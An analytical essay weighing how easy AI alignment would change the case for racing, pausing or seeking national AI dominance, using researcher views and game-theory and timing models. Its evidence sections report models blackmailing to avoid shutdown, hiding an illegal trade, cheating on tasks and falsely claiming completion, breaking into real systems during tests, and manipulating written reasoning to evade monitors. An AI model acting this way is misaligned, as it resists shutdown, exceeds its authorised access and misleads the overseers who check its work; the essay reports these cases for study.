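# How easy alignment changes the case for racing, pausing and national dominance

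## What the strategies are and what easy alignment would mean

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are building AI systems that grow more capable every few months. Several of them expect to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about how to approach that point. Some want their own side to get there first. Others want a halt until people understand the risks better. A third group would let the leading developers continue but keep the most dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to make a very capable AI system do what its developers intend. If this is close to impossible, a race ends badly whoever wins it. A halt becomes harder to justify the closer the problem is to ordinary engineering.

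### Terms and strategies

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or legitimate controllers intend. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In tests, most of the strongest models of early 2025 would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown, and alignment training removed that tendency from later models. Superalignment is the same task for systems much more capable than the people who oversee them. In 2023, Leike co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to solve superalignment by mid-2027 (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, AXRP podcast, 2023).

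The frontier is the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. In September 2026 it included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), discusses in *An Alien Mind*.

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get ahead of a rival. Pachocki's essay shows how a company can feel pressure to race even when it has doubts about racing. OpenAI steers its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, because the company believes it must do so to stay at the frontier. He says he is not recommending that the whole field greatly accelerate, and he calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

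A pause is a halt in building more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition holds. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sketched a conditional pause. If the evidence suggested that safety was close to unachievable, the company might push for a halt to AI progress while safety research continued. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Pachocki wants safety standards that a developer must meet before scaling further, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

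A democratic lead means that the United States and allied democracies are ahead of authoritarian states, above all China, in AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, defends such a lead in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He thinks export controls can give the United States some time, but that the larger task is to build more computing capacity and generate more electricity at home and in allied countries. A decisive advantage is a much larger lead, one that would let its holder impose its will on all rivals.

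Nonproliferation limits who obtains dangerous AI capabilities while the leading developers continue their work. For instance, a company might offer its strongest model only to governments and trusted partners. A government might restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Barak discusses both measures and is wary of applying either broadly.

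A government can easily combine these strategies. For example, it can race against a foreign rival while practising nonproliferation toward everyone else, and export controls serve both purposes.

### What counts as easy

For the purpose of choosing among these strategies, alignment would be easy if developers could get the behaviour they intend even from a superintelligent system, check that they had got it, and lose little time or money in doing so. The check matters as much as the behaviour, because without it developers could not distinguish the test results of an aligned model from those of a model that behaves well only under observation. A slow or expensive method would put careful developers behind careless ones. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also requires that people be able to get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence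 from these systems, which rules out a model that is safe only because it does nothing.

An aligned system can still do enormous harm if it obeys people with bad aims. Leike, who works at Anthropic, says that because the company can now correct its models easily, it would also be "pretty easy" to make "an evil version of Claude" that is just as smart. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal in front of it, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to general principles such as honesty when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to manipulate it. A model with only goal alignment would help a poisoner as diligently as anyone else. Easy alignment lets developers choose whether a model also has value alignment, so a developer who wants a model without it can build one.

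An easy method also doesn't guarantee that everyone will use it. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that even if a simple technical solution exists, some people will still build AI that single-mindedly wants something, because they badly want that thing themselves, think it wrong to make servile minds, or are curious to see what happens. He expected a catastrophic takeover by out-of-control AI to remain likely even then. A fair reply is that a company whose AI runs amok loses money and customers, so the profit motive favours safety once it is cheap. That reply applies better to large companies than to hobbyists and zealots. The premise of easy alignment therefore has to include the assumption that frontier developers apply the methods, whether or not less advanced developers do.

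### What the premise removes from the case for a pause

What many advocates of a pause fear most is loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. A pause gives people time to prevent this. If that time is not needed, a pause still has its downsides but no longer has its main benefit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-year pause would lower the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, eight from loss of control and two from other risks. Suppose also that the pause's harms are as bad as a five-point rise in that chance. The pause is then worthwhile. If alignment is easy, the eight points disappear, and the pause becomes a mistake because the remaining two-point benefit is smaller than the harms. But someone who expected the pause to lower the chance of catastrophe from other risks by six points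 would still support it. How much easy alignment weakens the case for pausing therefore depends on which other risks a pause would reduce, and by how much.

It includes misuse, in which people deliberately cause serious harm with AI that works as intended, and war between states that each command obedient AI. It also includes concentrated power, including the possibility that a small group uses AI to seize a government. Slow adaptation is another part. Laws, hospitals and employers need time to adapt between a capability's first appearance and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available. This interval is known as the adaptation buffer, and rapid progress may make it too short.

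People who are optimistic about alignment tend to name the same dangers. Anthropic's 2023 document said that in its most optimistic scenario the main remaining risks would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly a researcher at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that the classic alignment problem is mostly going away. The problems he says need attention instead include bioterrorism, markets that stop serving people, and the need to ensure that "nobody becomes God-Emperor Forever". His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says the threat shifts to "good old human conflict".

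If loss of control is no longer a risk, the remaining risks may grow or shrink. A general who cannot trust an AI system has a reason to keep it away from weapons, and a would-be autocrat who cannot trust one has a reason to keep human police, who might refuse an order. Reliably obedient AI would remove both reasons. But it would also be more useful for defence, such as detecting new diseases or repairing insecure software. Easy alignment removes one argument for stopping, and whether it also provides an argument for racing depends on the balance of these effects.

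### Why some researchers think alignment is tractable

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early and confident case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued that most children grow up reasonably decent even though nobody can read or rewire their brains, while developers can inspect every number inside a model, adjust all of them directly, and rerun an experiment as often as they like with the model's memory reset. Byrnes answered that much of this holds only for AI trained like present language models, and that a system that kept learning as it worked would spoil the experiments.

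In the same year, Anthropic described three possible kinds of world without committing itself to one. In the optimistic kind, existing training techniques are already largely enough. In the intermediate kind, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic kind, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), considered aligning superhuman systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and complained that hardly anyone was working on it seriously enough.

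Leike had grown nervous in early 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) and the new models cheated on tests and deceived people. He now thinks later evidence has not borne out that worry. His main measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system receives a scenario and tries to get the model being tested to misbehave, and another judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as the best of them. The remedies took little effort. A modest amount of extra training data brought blackmail-type behaviour to essentially zero, where it stayed. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which could inflate the scores, but Leike's team estimated the effect and judged it small compared with the improvement.

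Leike also argues that people do not have to align superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have grounds to trust, and they can judge its work because alignment research is their own field. That model then takes on the next problem. The argument is attractive, but it depends on checking research judgment, and Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on overseeing hard tasks without clear answers. A reader's comment under the post raises what seems to me the better objection: human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and a thousand copies of one model may all make the same one.

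Garriga-Alonso draws on a wider range of experiments. In one, an AI trading agent under pressure made an illegal insider trade and hid it, which looks like scheming. But the rate of such conduct fell to nearly 0 percent when the experimenters' instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they clearly encouraged it, so he reads the original result as the model's reasonable guess at what its bosses wanted. In another, researchers trained a model against a simple lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent. He also points out that models write out much of their reasoning, and nobody had found plans for a takeover in it. Others have also become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut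 his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

### The evidence on the other side

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of these observations but draws a different conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that current models are "pretty well aligned" but have not yet posed the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard. He argues that fixing a problem is comparatively simple when a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, and gets difficult when the work is too complex for the reader. He worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Because gathering money and influence helps a system succeed at these tasks, the training may produce a system with lasting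 goals of its own, and such a system would have a reason to act aligned during training so that its goals survive. In early 2024 he put the chance that this route would be catastrophic at 20–25 percent. Almost two years later he thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

Leike agrees that the work so far has been "on easy mode". The two men differ mainly in how much they expect its successes to carry over.

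Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts that the easy part is finished. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he described months of giving Anthropic's models large, hard-to-check tasks. The models stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without mentioning it. A second copy of the model, asked to review the work, often believed the first one's account. Greenblatt thinks training has rewarded work that looks successful, and does not think the models have hidden plans. He gave a 70 percent chance that the specific faults would shrink greatly within a year, but expected similar ones to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer. His usage is unusual, as he says, and ordinary programming work would show fewer of these faults. Still, his experience bears on whether developers can check that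 their models are aligned, and alignment research is full of hard-to-check tasks.

In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models in security tests had broken into the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack (Fortune, 2026). The models seem to have stayed on their assigned tasks throughout, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) classes the company's own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the testers had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access. This suggests that the models did not rebel, but they may still have been misaligned, because one of them carried on after recognising that its target was real. Barak uses the term "bounded misalignment"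 for cases like this, in which a model pursues its assigned task in a way its developers would not have wanted but has no secret agenda. He finds the pattern encouraging because models without a shared agenda can monitor one another.

Pachocki is less comfortable. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that OpenAI is losing some of its ability to verify alignment. The company mainly relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and its tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Barak had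 reached a similar judgment in March in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), where he argued that alignment improves as models become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

Even if alignment is solvable, people may not put in enough effort to solve it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, has said that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, as Transformer reports, and Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard the world tries. Developers have shown that they can correct bad behaviour with little effort when they can see it. Nobody has shown the same for systems whose work people cannot follow, so easy alignment is still an assumption, though serious people hold it. More good results from today's models may not settle the question because, as Anthropic warned in 2023, the worst scenarios could look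 like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

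## How misalignment risk enters the decision to race

The risk of misalignment gives a competitor a selfish reason to hold back. If a country builds a superintelligent system it cannot control, it suffers along with its rival, so it has to weigh that danger against the benefit of getting there first. Easy alignment would reduce the danger without reducing the benefit. Researchers have studied how much difference this makes using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

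### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

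A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Each team wins one time in n, so this loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take full precautions.

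The same reasoning leads teams to choose different levels of safety when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up and equals Δ/e, also capped at 1.

| What teams know | Probability of disaster at low µ | At high µ |
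|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) | 0, once µ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | 1 − µn/[(n+1)(en−e+1)] | (en−e+1)ⁿ/[(n+1)µⁿ], once µ ≥ en−e+1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n+1)] | 1 − µ/[e(n+1)] + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n+1)µⁿ], once µ ≥ e |

More enmity between teams raises the danger. More teams usually do too, although when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, an extra team makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. The danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that finds a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

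The effect of easy alignment depends on µ, which measures how much skill counts in the race relative to cutting corners. When µ is near zero, cutting corners decides the race and no team takes precautions. When µ is high, skill decides it and skimping on safety helps very little. For two teams at maximum enmity, the model's risk of disaster at µ = 1 is 50 percent if teams know nobody's skill, including their own, and 67 percent if they know only their own or know everyone's. At µ = 4, the risks in those three cases are 0, 8 and 23 percent. Alignment methods that are easy to apply would raise µ. The teams would still race, since the model does not let them stop, but they would have little reason to skip precautions.

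A partial improvement in alignment may help less. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better, and can choose a more powerful version or a safer one. Safety research makes each version less dangerous, so a state may deploy a more powerful one than it otherwise would. This response, called risk compensation, can raise the total risk in the model unless the technology is already fairly safe. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, such a rise is highly unlikely in practice, but competition could cancel the whole benefit of a breakthrough that aligned many systems but not all. Very large improvements avoid this problem because developers eventually run out of more powerful versions to switch to. Easy alignment would be that large an improvement,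 since it covers even superintelligence, but one good year of alignment research might not be.

### Changing the type of game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, let the players decline to race. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), they mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then revise them. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

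| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, revised to 5 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The original numbers describe a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. With the revised numbers, each side does best by matching its rival, whether that means racing or holding back. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the contest for superintelligence is this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma.

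Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its catastrophic risks. They also lower the value of racing alone, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and raise the value of mutual restraint, because cooperation would reduce the risks. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

The type of game depends on whether racing alone beats holding back together, so the cut from 2 to 1 does not change it. If alignment proved easy, restoring the 2 would still leave a stag hunt. But some of the rise from 3 to 5 comes from preventing misalignment, and easy alignment would remove that part. We cannot tell whether restraint would still rank highest from a table that only ranks outcomes.

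### A frontrunner and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rankings with quantities and lets one country start ahead. Each country either races, accepting a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A country that pauses can still win later, though its chances fall if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers.

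A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides. W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. C has no upper limit, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. If the countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a paused rival adds a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is a racer's safety level, here 0.85.

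Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds for each country. Let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It will join a rival's pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1,

and it will pause even while the rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

For two evenly matched countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, in what they call Trust, each country will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7, or doubling the uncertainty, lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

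A lead makes the frontrunner willing to pause at a lower C than the laggard. With Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. It will pause whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard keeps racing, an outcome called Subversion. The laggard takes the risk because it has little to lose, so a pause between unequal countries depends mostly on what the weaker one believes about the danger.

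Easy alignment is hard to represent in this model because s sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. Raising s to 0.99 makes racing nearly safe but also nearly useless, and the first threshold between equals rises only to about 3.8. In reality, a country that keeps building will get ahead of one that has stopped, however easy alignment is. If the racer keeps its original speed boost and only its risk falls to 1 percent, the threshold rises to about 38, meaning a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as victory is good before either country would honour a mutual pause.

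### A worked example

A simpler game with invented numbers makes the turning point easier to find. Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 0. A mutual pause is worth 60 to each side. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race, by one side or both, ends in disaster with probability p, and in a disaster each side loses 500.

| What happens | Payoff | If p = 2% | If p = 10% |
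|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| I race, rival pauses | 100 − 600p | 88 | 40 |
| Both race | 50 − 550p | 39 | −5 |
| I pause, rival races | −500p | −10 | −50 |

A side gains by breaking a mutual pause only if 100 − 600p is greater than 60, or p is below 40/600, about 6.7 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other.

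Mutual racing remains an equilibrium on both sides of the line. At p = 10 percent, it leaves each country worse off than losing a safe race would, but pausing alone is even worse. Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies a similar trap, in which states keep accelerating despite a catastrophic risk they acknowledge.

A pause can still be hard to keep after the threshold is crossed. The easier alignment is, the more confident each side must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. The required confidence is about one in three at p = 20 percent, 69 percent at p = 10 percent, and 96 percent at p = 7 percent. Below 6.7 percent, no level of confidence is enough, so the pause has to be enforced. At p = 2 percent, a side that cheats gains 28, so the expected penalty must exceed 28. If inspectors would catch only half of violations, the penalty itself must exceed 56.

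In general, the threshold is the value of winning minus the value of a mutual pause, divided by the value of winning plus the cost of disaster. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar formula with the value of a mutual pause set at zero. Under the post's formula, the threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who held that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. A threshold of even 50 percent would require disaster to be only as bad as winning is good, which few people believe about human extinction.

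The post correctly concludes that fear of defeat cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the value of losing does not appear in the formula. But the more a side fears defeat, the more it must trust its rival before pausing. If losing were worth −100 instead of 0, a side facing a 10 percent risk would need to be 82 percent sure that its rival would pause, up from 69. Ash expresses this fear when he argues that it is too late to respond once a rival has secretly built an aligned superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, similarly expected arms control to fail because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

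### Counting every catastrophe

The disaster in this arithmetic can be something other than a loss of control, including risks that easy alignment leaves in place, such as misuse and war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower risks: a build-up of social disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) count misuse and war among the harms of accelerating. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) finds that accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

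The risk p should therefore include war and misuse as well as loss of control. Suppose that a race carries a 10 percent risk of losing control and a separate 3 percent risk of catastrophic war or misuse, about 13 percent in all. Mutual restraint is then stable. Easy alignment removes the 10 percent risk and leaves the 3 percent, which turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk from war and misuse is instead 8 percent, restraint can survive easy alignment, but each side must be about 85 percent confident that the other will hold back, up from about 40 percent. Easy alignment always makes a pause harder to keep, but it makes a pause unstable only if the remaining risks fall below the threshold.

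Two kinds of harm should be left out of p, in full or in part. The first is harm that a mutual pause would not prevent. If terrorists have a 3 percent chance of causing the same disaster with the AI that already exists, a mutual pause is worth about 43 instead of 60, and the threshold rises to 9.5 percent. The second is harm that falls only on the loser. Using obedient AI to subjugate a rival is terrible, but the prospect does not deter the victor. It makes losing worse, so each side is more afraid to stop. Only the dangers that a racer expects to share discourage it from racing, though advocates of restraint sometimes count all the dangers of a race as if they did.

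### Where the assumptions matter

The example assumes that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do. But a country racing alone could take more care, because no rival is close behind. Suppose that it faces a 3 percent risk, and that two racers face 15 percent. Breaking a pause is then worth 82, which is still better than keeping it, because the decision depends on the risk of racing alone. But a country whose rival is already racing gets −15 by staying out and −32.5 by joining, so it should stay out. This is the game of chicken, in which each side tries to commit first and hopes that the other will give way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, partly because extinction may be much worse than domination. Easy alignment would shrink the gap between the two risks and make joining the race more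 attractive again.

The payoffs are also guesses. Abraham and colleagues give the country that comes second a positive payoff, since it can adopt the technology once it exists. If coming second is worth 40 in the example, a mutual race is worth more than a mutual pause whenever p is below about 1.8 percent. Both sides then prefer to race, and there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve. Very easy alignment could produce this situation if the benefits of AI spread widely and the other risks of racing are small. A reader of the philosophy teacher's post pointed out that an ageing leader might value winning more than the country does, because they see superintelligence as a chance to live far longer.

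Each side also has to guess what the other believes. If one country thinks p is 15 percent and its rival thinks it is 2 percent, the rival has a reason to cheat, and the cautious country's estimate does not protect it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that competitors compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Better information about capabilities can therefore help or hurt, so Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance is always safest looks too strong.

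For now, companies do most of the building, and they may not want what their government wants. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government might therefore want restraint when its own companies do not, although they, unlike a foreign rival, are subject to its laws. It is also uncertain whether the other country is racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no true race to AGI had begun, and that acting as if one had could start it.

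Finally, most of these games end with one decision and one winner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms earn profits along the way and continuously adjust their speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face an ongoing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. In the simplest version, this risk is a fixed rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is the only equilibrium. Between that value and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace themselves to match safety knowledge. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at every point is not.

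With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it moves at nine-tenths. A risk of 0.3 therefore leads to a race in the first case and pacing in the second. The effect of easy alignment depends on why it is easy. If powerful AI is seldom dangerous even when it advances faster than safety research, λ is low and the firms race. If it is dangerous but safety research moves fast, each firm gives up little speed by staying within what it knows to be safe, and pacing becomes easier to sustain.

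Pacing at intermediate risk also depends on how soon a firm would find out that its rival had sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds, and beyond a certain length pacing breaks down. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

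## What a pause costs and what it buys

In the games above, the value of a mutual pause was given. That value depends on how much danger each year of waiting removes and on what people go without in the meantime. If alignment is easy, there is less danger to remove, and the AI that people are waiting for is more likely to do them good.

### A rule for delay

A further year of delay is worthwhile if

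fall in the chance of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > cost of a year's wait.

The losses from a pause include the people whom AI would have saved and any reduction it would have made in other dangers. These losses need to be compared each year with how much another year's pause would reduce the danger from AI, because that reduction usually shrinks as the danger does.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, only the 8 billion people now alive count, and aligned AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year (about half the current total), then a year's delay would lose 0.375 percent of those 8 billion lives. To save more lives than it loses in expectation, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points.

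If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives on average, and the delay passes. If the risk is 1 percent, the same proportional cut saves only 8 million lives on average, and the delay fails. Starting from 10 percent, ten such years in a row would pass, leaving the risk at about 3.5 percent, and the eleventh would fail. Once the total risk is below 0.375 percent, even a year of delay that removed all of it would fail.

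The figure of 30 million is a guess. New treatments need trials and factories, so AI would not save that many people at first. But a slow rollout doesn't reduce the harm of delay, because waiting a year pushes the whole schedule back by a year. Delay would do less harm if medicine advanced without superintelligence, or if AI cured the diseases of old age but did not slow ageing itself. In that second case, most of the people saved would gain only a few years, while extinction would also kill children with most of their lives ahead of them.

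### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He has long warned about human extinction, but here he asks only what would be best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. By this measure, any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

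The fuller version lets people wait while safety improves. Before launch, people die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, the rate m₁ is 1/1,400. A launch at time t kills everyone with probability p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

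The first term is the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table gives the result for different levels of risk today (across the top) and different speeds of safety progress.

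| Share of risk removed each year | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | now | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | now | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
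| 90% | now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 1.7 months | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out the error in a comment on the paper, and the formula confirms the correction.

It makes sense to wait longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, there is usually no point in waiting. When the risk is low, launching at once is nearly always best.

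If alignment is easy, the case for a pause depends on why it is easy. If existing methods are nearly good enough, today's risk is low and a pause is a mistake. But if the solution is close and still unfinished, today's risk may be high. If that risk is 50 percent and work removes 90 percent of it a year, the best pause lasts 1.7 years. Someone who is optimistic about alignment can therefore still have good reason to support a short pause.

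Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting. Its death rate of 2.5 percent implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but he puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The figures differ because he gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, whereas most people die late in life. When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting is better under his formula only if the risk is above 18.6 percent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 percent.

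Some results also depend heavily on the assumptions. At 50 percent risk and 1 percent yearly progress, the basic model favours launching now. If people value each future year of life 3 percent less than the year before it, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again. Adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life raises the best wait to 4.4 years. The results for a 1 percent risk vary much less. In all of these versions, the best wait is zero unless safety work removes 99 percent of the risk in a year, and even then it is under two months.

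### When to pause, and what to do with the time

Bostrom also lets the speed of safety progress vary, and he expects it to jump once developers can study the actual system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, that point is five years away. Safety work then removes risk at 70 percent a year for about four months and at 25 percent a year for the following year, before slowing down. If today's risk is 20 percent, the best pause after that point is about nine months, and at 50 percent it is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the first five years, the best strategy in the model, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to do so and save the waiting for the end.

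In another version, Bostrom assumes the developer doesn't know how risky the system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, and the developer learns about it from occasional tests. In the five-year scenario, the developer would wait about 1.1 years on average even if the true risk was 1 percent. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since the average risk is 50 percent. Still, if alignment is easy and nobody knows it yet, some delay may be worthwhile to find out.

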